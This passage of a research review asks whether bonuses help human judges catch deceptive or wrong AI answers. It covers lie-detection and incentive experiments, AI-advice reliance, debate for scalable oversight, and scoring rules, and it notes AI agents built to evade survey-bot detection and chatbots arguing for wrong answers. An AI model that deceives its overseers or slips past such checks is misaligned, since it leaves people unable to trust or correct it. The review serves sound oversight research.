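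To find careless workers, researchers often mix in check questions whose answers they already know. Workers normally can't tell these from the other questions, but Hettiachchi and colleagues tried a visible version that showed workers their mistakes right after they answered. Their MTurk workers had to draw a box around every face in photographs containing one to 14 faces. The score measured how well the boxes overlapped with the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero. The average was 73.7 out of 100 under ordinary pay and 75.5 with visible check questions.

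Two changes to the pay made the work worse. The score fell to 69.1 when Hettiachchi and colleagues paid for each photograph in proportion to the number of faces, and to 59.5 when they offered four cents per photograph and a bonus of four cents for each further face boxed correctly. Neither scheme was meant to be more generous than ordinary pay. The bonus replaced money that workers would otherwise have expected for finishing the task, and Hettiachchi and colleagues think people were unwilling to do the extra work for money that was only promised. Their best design gave check questions at the start and during the work, with warnings and bonuses that depended on the results. Such feedback can teach people what they are missing, and the design improved accuracy by about 7% over ordinary pay.

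### Citations, code and tone

Neither Ho and colleagues nor Hettiachchi and colleagues studied deception, so applying their results to it is an inference. More effort should help judges check citations, because a judge who opens the cited paper can discover that a quotation isn't there. It should also help them test code, provided that the extra tests check something new and don't just add to the simple ones that Wen and colleagues' evaluators relied on. But a bonus can increase effort only if judges have time to do more, and the three-minute limit on Wen and colleagues' reading task left them little.

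Judging the tone of a short text may be more like transcribing accented speech. A person can read a chatbot's reply five times and still not know whether "perhaps" is a sign of lying. Asking more questions had no clear benefit in RogueAI, which fits this view, although the number of questions is a crude measure of effort. The reward for trying would also be small. If a second reading raised a judge's accuracy from 54% to 56%, a bonus of one dollar per correct verdict would earn the judge only two cents more, on average, for that reading.

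Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, had 1,135 MTurk workers name the main emotion in ten tweets and offered all of them a possible ten-cent bonus, described in one of six ways. The description made no difference with plainly emotional tweets. With sarcastic or confusing ones, workers agreed with each other most when the bonus was for answers that matched other people's and were also "novel", and least when it was for showing "additional effort". So incentives can affect judgments of tone, at least when the text is hard to interpret. The experiment had no group without a bonus, and Madjiheurem and colleagues based the correct answers on what most workers chose. Majority opinion would be a poor standard for judging lies, because judges tend to misjudge the same people, and a bonus for agreement would reward shared mistakes.

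A pilot study that pays judges a flat rate could show which kinds of AI deception they detect better when they try harder. The researcher would record how long each judge took and compare that with accuracy. Ideally, the study would randomly require some judges to spend longer, since people may be slow just because a case is hard. Experiments that pay people to catch human liars, or to judge arguments between AI systems, provide more direct evidence on whether pay helps than any comparison with spotting typos.

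### When the judge is a chatbot

All such experiments assume that a person makes the judgment. Sehgal and colleagues checked how often online participants get help from ChatGPT by matching the chat histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% had used it on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those. Slightly over half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, as verdicts on deception usually do. Among assisted submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the study banned AI in 60 cases, and the researchers running those studies had paid for all 60. The true rate of AI help may be higher, because the histories did not cover other chatbots.

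In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected AI use in 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 84% of 49 MTurk participants, judging mainly by what people copied and pasted and by their admissions. Across their surveys, suspected users took longer than the rest (a median of about ten minutes, compared with six), although this difference could be due to chance. Only 67% of suspected users passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. This is a problem for Ho and colleagues' test, because a participant passing text to and from a chatbot can look like one who is thinking hard.

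Some online participants may be AI agents rather than people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that could complete surveys with coherent, human-seeming answers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, then looked for such agents on seven platforms. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the study's five best tests, which was not reliably more than the 2.4% of people who failed when tested in person. On MTurk, 41% failed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that put the share of suspicious responses at about 16% on MTurk and below 1% across twelve other providers. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the detection tool used in that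 study. The two estimates for MTurk differ greatly, but both studies found far more suspicious responses there than on Prolific.

Contamination can push results in either direction. Suppose people judge 54% of messages correctly and a chatbot judges 80% correctly. If a bonus raises the share of verdicts that come from the chatbot from 1% to 10%, measured accuracy rises by more than two percentage points, although no person has become a better judge. Crude scripts that click at random would lower measured accuracy instead. If they produced 40% of the responses, people who were right 60% of the time would appear to be right only 56% of the time. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, also describe an indirect effect they call spillover, in which people who merely expect AI to be involved may become less trusting. In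 a deception study, that could shift their threshold for judging a message deceptive.

Higher pay could lead more participants to use AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in studies with higher rewards, though these studies may have differed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. It escaped detection but cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. A bonus of ten euros per correct verdict would cover that cost. Asking participants not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by none of the 50 Prolific participants they had asked and by four of the 50 they had not, but these numbers are too small to be sure. Researchers who compare bonuses with flat pay should look for AI use in each group separately, because a low overall rate could hide a difference between the groups.

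## Are more motivated judges better at catching lies?

Extra effort may not help people catch liars. Porter, McCabe and colleagues (2007), in *Genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration … or is it?*, showed 151 people videos of 12 speakers who were each lying or telling the truth about a personal experience. The researchers randomly assigned each judge to high or low motivation, and to accurate feedback, inaccurate feedback or none. The highly motivated judges were right 46% of the time, compared with 60% for the less motivated ones, yet they were more confident.

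The highly motivated judges also had a lower hit rate and a higher false-alarm rate. A change of threshold can't explain this, because it would have moved both rates in the same direction. The motivated judges must have become worse at telling liars from honest speakers. If half the speakers were lying and the judges had neutral thresholds, sensitivity (d') was about 0.5 with low motivation and −0.2 with high motivation. A negative d' means that the judges were more suspicious of honest speakers than of liars.

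### Tunnel vision or the wrong clues

Porter and colleagues attribute the harm from high motivation to tunnel vision, in which a judge fixes on one impression and stops considering others. Their main evidence is that feedback reduced this harm, even when the feedback was inaccurate, though it made no difference to accuracy overall. False feedback can't teach judges which clues work, so the researchers think that feedback of any kind makes judges reconsider how they are deciding. They recommend that professional lie-catchers regularly discuss their verdicts with colleagues.

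The feedback result is less certain than the overall loss. Two levels of motivation and three kinds of feedback make six groups, with about 25 judges and 300 verdicts in each. A difference in accuracy between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, even if every verdict is independent.

An earlier experiment, *Detecting Deception and Judge's Involvement* (Forrest and Feldman, 2000), also found that judges who cared less were more accurate. It involved 66 people, some highly involved in the task and some relatively uninvolved, who watched videotaped statements. Forrest and Feldman had predicted this result for a different reason. They assumed that involved judges would concentrate on a speaker's words, that uninvolved judges would watch the speaker's behaviour, and that behaviour gives liars away more often than words do.

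That last assumption is doubtful, because Bond and DePaulo's judges did about as well with transcripts as with video and sound. The choice between the two explanations also matters for AI, because a chatbot's written reply has no gestures or facial expressions. Forrest and Feldman's explanation therefore gives no reason to expect motivated readers to do worse, whereas tunnel vision could affect readers as easily as viewers.

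In *Verbal and nonverbal behaviour as a basis for credibility attribution*, Reinhard and Sporer (2008) tested whether motivation changes which clues people use to judge credibility. They made four versions of a two-minute film in which a woman called Anna shows her flat to a prospective tenant. Her account was plausible or implausible, and she either seemed calm or fidgeted and looked away. The researchers told half of their 160 psychology students that the study was very important and that their personal judgments mattered. They told the rest that the data were for an introductory methods course.

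Both groups trusted the calm Anna more, but only the involved students took account of what she said. On a nine-point scale of credibility, they gave her 5.85 when her account was plausible and 4.81 when it was not. The uninvolved students gave her 4.70 and 4.60. This result supports the first part of Forrest and Feldman's explanation, that involvement draws attention to words, but it fits less well with tunnel vision, because the involved students used more of the evidence. They were also more trusting overall (5.33, compared with 4.65), whereas Porter and colleagues' motivated judges accused honest speakers more often.

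Anna was an amateur actress following a script, so there was no lie to detect and therefore no way to measure accuracy. Reinhard and Sporer point out that using more clues helps only if the clues are signs of deception. A motivated reader who checks whether a chatbot's story makes sense should do better when its lies contradict each other, but would gain little in RogueAI, where the liar was recognizable mostly by its style.

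Two further experiments by Reinhard and Sporer varied distraction instead of motivation. In one, 144 students watched a man explain to his girlfriend why he had missed an appointment. The students trusted a plausible excuse more than an implausible one only when they were not distracted. A reward may therefore do little for judges who are too distracted to think about what they are reading.

### How much twelve speakers can show

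Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments they need in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. To detect a rise from 54% to 58%, they need 7.85 × 0.492 / 0.0016, or about 2,400 judgments per group. A rise of four points may sound trivial, but it would double a typical judge's d' from 0.2 to 0.4. To detect a rise of only two points, they would need about 9,700 judgments per group.

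Porter and colleagues collected 1,812 judgments, about 900 for each level of motivation. An experiment of that size can reliably detect a difference of six or seven points, but not a smaller one. They found a difference of 14 points, so a shortage of judgments is not the main problem.

The small number of speakers is more worrying. Suppose motivation made judges 42 points less accurate on four speakers and had no effect on the other eight. Average accuracy would fall by 14 points, but with a different dozen speakers it might not fall at all. Recruiting more judges to watch the same videos would not solve this problem.

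Levine and colleagues measured how much the choice of speakers affects average accuracy. They repeatedly simulated small experiments by sampling from 19,348 judgments that 50 people had made of one another's answers. Average accuracy varied more between simulated experiments when 500 people judged one speaker (a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points) than when one person judged 500 speakers (3.2 points). The researchers recommend at least 20 speakers for an experiment with 50 judges, and they distrust averages below 45% or above 65% that come from only a few speakers.

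Both of Porter and colleagues' averages are within that range, though 46% is barely inside it. But each sender in the simulations answered some questions truthfully and others falsely. Those who looked honest were easy to judge when they told the truth and hard to judge when they lied, and these effects partly cancelled out. They can't cancel when each speaker tells only one story, so results from 12 speakers are less reliable than the simulations suggest. The experiment is reasonable evidence that motivation can make judges worse, but it doesn't establish that it usually does.

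### Paying for correct verdicts

Later experiments found that offering money for correct verdicts neither lowered nor raised accuracy. In *Fooled twice*, Köbis and colleagues (2021) asked 210 people to spot deepfakes, realistic videos manipulated with AI. One group could earn money for accuracy, another received a message meant to raise awareness of deepfakes, and a control group got neither. Each person judged 16 videos of about ten seconds. Overall accuracy was 57.6%, and neither the money nor the message improved it.

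One possible reason is that everyone was already trying. Average self-rated motivation was 6.25 out of 7 in the paid group and 6.19 in the control group. People may exaggerate how hard they tried, but these ratings are no evidence that the money increased their motivation. The paid group also made only about 1,150 judgments, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of three or four points. Spotting a deepfake means noticing flaws in a picture, which may have little in common with noticing that a speaker is lying.

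Shuster, Inzelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Lie to my face*, studied actual lies, each a single word long. Pairs of people sat facing each other, and one heard the Hebrew word for "line" or "tree" through an earphone. That person then said one of the two words aloud, and the other judged whether it was the word on the recording. After each person had made 80 attempts, the researchers began paying judges the equivalent of about 24 US cents for every correct verdict, but detection stayed at chance.

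This is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter. The paid round always came second, so boredom could have hidden a benefit. Shuster and colleagues also started paying the senders to mislead, so the judges may have faced better liars. Judges never learned whether they had been right, so they had no way to improve with practice. The researchers also measured detection only by the hit rate, which leaves sensitivity unknown.

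The senders' faces showed signs of lying. The researchers had attached electrodes to the senders' cheeks and eyebrows, and a program that analysed the muscle activity separated lies from truths with an average accuracy of 73%. But electrodes can pick up movements too slight for anyone to see, so offering judges a bonus would not help them see those movements.

### A month's income for a right answer

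A few cents may be too little to make anyone think harder. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much larger rewards on 1,236 university students in Nairobi, though none of the tasks involved detecting lies. Each student first answered two questions about one of four well-known reasoning errors for a flat fee. They then answered two questions about a different one of these errors, with a bonus for correct answers. The bonus was $1.30 for some students and $130 for others, which was more than the typical participant's monthly income of about $120.

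Students who could earn $130 took about 40% longer over each question than those who could earn $1.30. They did clearly better only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. The share of correct answers on this test rose from 38% to 48%. On the other tasks, the changes ranged from a fall of about five points to a rise of about seven, and none was statistically significant.

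One of the unaffected tasks asks students to check for a lie by logic, without cues from the speaker's manner or tone of voice. A friend who doesn't always tell the truth claims that every card in his deck with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show a 3, an 8, green and brown, and the student must turn over only those that could expose a lie. The answer is the 8 and the brown card, because only an even number paired with brown would break the rule.

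Another task is closer to a problem in AI oversight. People estimate the chance that a woman with a positive test result has breast cancer, if one woman in a hundred has it and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance is only 7.8%, and most people greatly overestimate it. When Enke and colleagues worded the problem in percentages, only about one student in ten got close to the right answer, and the large bonus didn't help. Someone relying on an automatic lie detector would face the same problem if the detector had those error rates and one AI answer in a hundred were deceptive, because more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

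Enke and colleagues think that money helps people overcome a gut feeling but doesn't give them a method they lack. Anyone who checks the answer of 10 shillings can see that it is wrong, whereas the cancer problem requires a way of combining the numbers. Across the tasks, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. The bonus also barely changed their confidence, unlike high motivation in Porter and colleagues' study. A group of 68 economists and economics students had expected much larger gains, predicting on average that performance would improve by about a quarter when the bonus rose from $1.30 to $130.

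Reviews of earlier experiments give similar reasons to doubt that motivation helps. *Reducing cheap talk?* (2025) describes a review of 131 experiments by Bonner and colleagues, who found that pay was less likely to help with judgments and choices than with memory, clerical work or watching for a signal. It also cites Camerer and Hogarth, who found a handful of studies in which pay made people perform worse, presumably because they switched to methods that took more effort but were less accurate. Motivated judges who study a speaker's every glance may be making the same mistake.

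### How payoffs move the threshold

Rewards and penalties can also change a judge's verdicts without making the judge any better or worse at detecting lies. If missing a deceptive answer is very costly, it makes sense to accuse on weaker evidence, and signal detection theory gives the best threshold. Suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing, a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. When a case arouses suspicion x, the judge should call it deceptive if

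P(honest | x) × F < P(deceptive | x) × M

The left side is the expected cost of an accusation and the right side is the expected cost of letting the case pass. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

p(x | deceptive) / p(x | honest) > β, where β = [P(honest) / P(deceptive)] × (F / M)

The ratio on the left, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often deceptive cases arouse that amount of suspicion than honest ones do. If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, and x is the distance from the midpoint between them in standard deviations, the logarithm of this ratio is d' times x. The judge should therefore accuse whenever x is greater than ln β / d'. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives the same formula for the best threshold.

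Now suppose that half of all cases are deceptive and a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. Then β is 0.2 and its logarithm is −1.61. For a judge with a d' of 2, the best threshold is about 0.8 standard deviations below the midpoint. For a judge with a d' of 0.2, it is about eight standard deviations below, where practically no cases fall, so this judge should call everything deceptive. The table compares these thresholds with a neutral one, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm and each miss as five.

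| Judge | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 0.2 | Neutral | 54% | 46% | 54% | 138 |
| d' = 0.2 | Best for these costs | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| d' = 2 | Neutral | 84% | 16% | 84% | 48 |
| d' = 2 | Best for these costs | 96% | 42% | 77% | 30 |

The weak judge should ignore the evidence and flag every case, because the evidence is never strong enough to justify the risk of a miss. Even a case that seems unusually honest, three standard deviations below the midpoint, has a 35% chance of being deceptive. Letting it pass would lose 1.8 units on average, compared with 0.6 for flagging it. The better judge can safely let many cases pass, including 58% of the honest ones.

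Both judges become less accurate when they respond sensibly to the costs. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that higher stakes had made them worse judges, even though the weak judge's costs fell by almost two thirds.

The base rate matters just as much. If only one case in a hundred is deceptive and the costs stay the same, β rises to 19.8. The judge with a d' of 0.2 should then flag nothing, while the judge with a d' of 2 should flag about 31% of deceptive cases and fewer than 1% of honest ones.

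People seldom shift their thresholds by the full amount the formula gives. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which volunteers distinguished high tones from low ones and earned four times as much for a correct "high" as for a correct "low". The best threshold was 0.40 standard deviations from neutral, towards answering "high". Volunteers without anxiety or low mood shifted by only 0.13 on average, and those with such symptoms leaned slightly towards "low". Judges of lies may shift even less, because accusing somebody is socially awkward, unlike naming a tone.

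When half the cases are deceptive, a bonus that pays the same for every correct verdict favours neither answer. It gives a truth-biased judge a reason to become neutral, but this barely affects accuracy. For Bond and DePaulo's typical judge, the gain would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. If such a bonus raised accuracy from 54% to 58%, the judges would almost certainly have become better at telling lies from truths. A change in how readily judges call something a lie couldn't explain a fall to 46%, because with an even split it can't push a better-than-chance judge below 50%. Researchers would learn very little from a bonus paid only for lies caught, with no penalty for false alarms, since any judge could earn the maximum by calling everything deceptive.

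Judges' thresholds for believing a statement can shift without financial incentives. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) found that police investigators tended to believe confessions, including false ones. In a second experiment, telling participants that exactly half the confessions were true removed this tendency but did not make them more accurate or less confident.

A fair test of whether pay helps should therefore use a balanced bonus and report hit rates and false-alarm rates separately. It should also collect enough judgments and have many different models play the liar. If 100 paid and 100 unpaid readers each judged 24 finished RogueAI interrogations, for example, researchers would have 2,400 judgments per group. They would need more if verdicts on the same interrogation tended to agree.

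## What do incentives change when an AI supplies or argues for the answer?

People who check AI systems often have to decide whether to accept an answer, warning or argument that an AI has already given. A bonus might make these judges better at telling good advice from bad. It might also just make them follow the AI less, which helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right.

### Wrong answers about films

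Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could ask a chatbot for advice. The researchers had picked questions that the chatbot's model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

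In three of the experiments, half the participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. In the third experiment, which had 843 participants, a reminder of the stakes appeared with every question.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Requests for advice, out of six |
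|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | – |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | – |
| AI available, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 5.27 |
| AI available, stakes | 8% | 16% | 4.53 |

The stakes made people ask the chatbot for advice less often and decline more questions, but most of their reliance on it remained. People with both the chatbot and the stakes answered 92% of the questions and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents for people without the chatbot and nothing for someone who declined every question.

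Confidence probably explains why the money did not have a larger effect. In the second experiment, people's average confidence in their answers was 30 out of 100 without the chatbot and 76 with it. With money at stake, people who had the chatbot still averaged 74. A penalty for errors can discourage people from answering when they think they are guessing, but answering looks like a good bet to anyone that confident.

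When the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, the results were much the same. The stakes raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, and people still declined only 7% of the questions.

The wrong advice in these experiments came from hallucination, not deception, and participants had no reason to suspect that they were being deceived. The rise in accuracy from 11% to 16% doesn't show that money made anyone better at spotting a bad answer. Because the advice was almost always wrong, people who ignored it more often would tend to score better even if they chose when to ignore it at random.

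### Good and bad advice from the same chatbot

To test whether incentives help people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, researchers need a chatbot that is sometimes right. Shaw and Nave (2026) used one in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. They could consult a chatbot that answered some questions correctly and argued confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when its answer was wrong.

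The third experiment added incentives. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and after each question they learned whether they had been right. The others got neither incentives nor feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with incentives and feedback rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

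General distrust of the chatbot could not have produced both changes. Sensitivity (d') rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2, counting the rejection of a wrong answer as a hit and the rejection of a correct one as a false alarm. This is a large improvement, but people chose when to consult the chatbot, so the two groups may have asked it about different questions. Even with the incentives, people followed its wrong answers more often than they rejected them.

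Shaw and Nave did not test money and feedback separately. On a question for which the chatbot was unavailable, the combination raised accuracy from 42% to 64%. This is about twice the gain that Enke and colleagues got on the same kind of question by raising a bonus from $1.30 to $130. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, since Shaw and Nave's control group had no bonus, but the difference suggests that feedback accounted for much of the improvement. People who learn that an obvious-looking answer was wrong have reason to be more careful on the next question, and to trust the chatbot less if it recommended that answer. People who oversee AI systems may not get such feedback until much later, if at all.

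Incentives are also unusually well suited to these questions, because people who think harder can catch a wrong answer with simple arithmetic. Thinking harder would not help them check a fact such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

### When deferring to the AI pays

Some reliance is a sensible response to the cost of effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who can accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out costs λ in time and trouble, whatever the result. If the AI is right with probability P(AI) and the person with probability P(H), accepting is the better choice when

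P(AI) × γ − (1 − P(AI)) × β ≥ P(H) × γ − (1 − P(H)) × β − λ

which simplifies to

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a judge earns 50 cents for a correct verdict and loses 50 cents for a wrong one, and checking feels like 20 cents' worth of trouble. The judge should check the AI's answer only if that would make them at least 20 percentage points more accurate than the AI. If the stakes are ten times as large, a gain of two points is enough.

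Higher stakes therefore encourage independent judgment only in people who think they can do better than the AI. Under the formula, people who wrongly believe that the AI is more accurate should accept its answer however much money is involved. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants may have been in this position, since access to the chatbot more than doubled their confidence.

Holstein and colleagues also tested whether a bonus for independent work would help. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted pictures. Each picture came with an AI's answer and an indication of its confidence, and participants could accept the answer or choose their own. One group earned six pence for every correct answer. A second earned three pence for every correct answer, plus three more if they had chosen it themselves. A third earned three pence, plus six more if they had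 chosen the correct answer themselves and the AI was not confident.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same pay for all correct answers | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for any independent answer | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses cut reliance by more than half but hardly changed accuracy, partly because people in the second group often declined the AI's answer and then entered the same answer themselves. They did this about 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the first group. Some must have agreed with the AI after looking at the picture, but others admitted that they wanted the bonus. The targeted bonus worked better on the pictures it was meant for, which people usually identify better than the AI. Accuracy on those pictures rose from 50% to 57%.

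An organisation that rewarded its reviewers for overruling an AI could run into the same problem. They would reject more answers and might appear to have become more careful.

### Research that confirms the AI's answer

Money might do more if people had the time and means to check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Confirmation bias*, as part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right three times out of four. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

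In the first study, 192 Prolific users answered four questions, discussed each with a chatbot and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by adopting the AI's original answers. Half of them knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, but this had no significant effect.

To earn the bonus, however, a participant had to question the chatbot in a way that raised another AI's accuracy on 72 similar questions by at least ten percentage points when that AI imitated the questioning. The participant's own verdicts did not count. Nobody earned the bonus, and most participants probably had no idea how to try, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of paying people for correct answers.

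Half of the participants also read an AI-written case for each answer before their discussion. This did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the AI's original answer was wrong, perhaps because a person who has read only one side does not know what to ask.

The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain through Upwork to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants stated their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

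The lists did not improve average accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. People also became more confident in the AI's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An AI's argument for a wrong answer usually includes many true statements, and someone who confirms three of them may trust the conclusion more even though a fourth statement is wrong.

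The 67 people in the first wave of recruitment received $17.50 per question regardless of accuracy. The 39 in the second wave received the same fee plus $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, up to $675 extra. In the second wave, confidence in wrong answers still rose after research. Average accuracy was 72% to 74% in the first wave and 74% to 75% in the second, depending on whether participants had the lists.

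This is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to waves at random and changed the instructions at the same time. The bonus also gave people less reason to work hard than its size suggests. When an AI is usually right, people can earn most of a bonus for correct verdicts by always agreeing with it, which here would have earned them about $506 of the $675 on average. Raising accuracy from 75% to 80% would have added only about $34, in return for careful work over roughly 16 hours of research.

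Ten other freelancers answered the same questions with no help from an AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, the wider spread could be luck. It could also be that seeing the AI's answers moved people's scores closer to the AI's own, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones.

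### Overruling an accurate lie detector

People can also trust an AI too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people read short accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines at work, half of which contained lies. Each account appeared beside a verdict that participants believed came from an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up the verdicts, which were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Participants could see the verdict while they rated the account on a slider between "deceptive" and "truthful".

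Participants using the accurate detector reached an AUROC of 0.76, while the detector alone reached 0.90. These scores correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.0 for the participants and about 1.8 for the detector. Participants would have matched the detector's performance if they had copied its answers.

On a 100-point scale, participants moved the accurate detector's accusations an average of 17 points towards "truthful", but moved its favourable verdicts only three points towards "deceptive". This looks like truth bias, and the researchers suggest that people dislike accusing someone of lying. But truth bias can't be the whole explanation, because moving every rating towards "truthful" by the same amount would have left their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Participants must also have reordered the cases using their own impressions, which were worse than the detector's.

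According to the study's title, people depart most from confident accusations. This finding calls for some caution, because someone who ignored the detector and left every slider near the middle would also differ most from its most extreme scores. The difference between accusations and favourable verdicts is harder to explain this way.

All participants received a flat £1.80, so nobody lost money by overruling the detector. It is unclear whether a bonus would have helped. Participants already rated their motivation at almost nine out of ten, and those who reported more motivation did not stay closer to the detector. Those who thought they were better than the detector departed from it more. A bonus might persuade the others to follow it, but people who overrate their ability could reasonably respond to higher stakes by trusting themselves more.

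People told the lies in this study, and real detectors have usually been less accurate than this one. The study is still useful because it shows that following the AI less can be a mistake, whereas it was an improvement in the experiments on films and reasoning problems.

### Judging an argument between two experts

Another way to help a judge is to have a second AI argue against the first. In a debate experiment, two speakers who know the relevant facts argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

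In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used 19 people as both speakers and judges, most of them from New York University's debating team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the speakers could read, though they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant. When GPT-4 argued instead, accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies.

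The following year, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with AI speakers. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another AI rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no arguments. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. The researchers started with 30 judges from Pareto, an annotation company, and kept 21 based on how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another.

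Later work made these results look less general. Recchia and colleagues point out that an ordinary model argues for the answer it chooses, which is usually right, rather than for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who goes along with it will do well. They describe an experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2024) in which AI judges heard from an expert that chose its own side. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but it helped when the expert had chosen wrongly. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with debate, or any similar method, than with a leading model that was free to choose its side. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 are therefore good evidence that an opponent protects judges from a dishonest expert, but poor evidence that judges would gain much when the expert is usually honest.

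These experiments compared ways of arguing and did not vary how judges were paid. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour regardless of performance and relied on a leaderboard to motivate them. When they studied the debates that judges got wrong, they found that a quarter of those judges had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. They suggest a stronger incentive to be correct as one remedy. A bonus could plausibly help here, because the judges could have obtained more evidence by waiting for another round.

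### Paying judges for honest confidence

In oversight, a judge's confidence helps determine which cases need a second look. But paying a fixed sum for each correct verdict gives judges no reason to report their confidence truthfully. The scheme Wen and colleagues used to pay people for judging programs was worse, because it gave them a reason to claim certainty even when they were guessing.

A proper scoring rule solves this problem by making an honest report the most profitable one. A simple example is the quadratic rule. If a judge gives probability r to the answer that turns out to be correct, the score is

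1 − (1 − r)²

A judge who is 70% sure of an answer and reports 70% scores 0.91 if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the judge has given the correct answer only 30% and scores 0.51. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If the judge reports 100% instead, the score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected score is only 0.70.

The same holds at any level of confidence. If the judge's real confidence is q, reporting r lowers the expected score by (r − q)², which is zero only when the report is honest.

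Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic rule, which gives the judge log₂ r minus a small penalty for each extra round. A perfect score is zero, and a judge who says 50% gets −1. The table shows the expected score under each rule for a judge who is really 70% sure, leaving out the penalty for rounds.

| Confidence the judge claims | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −1.00 |
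| 70% | 0.79 | −0.88 |
| 90% | 0.75 | −1.10 |
| 100% | 0.70 | Unlimited loss |

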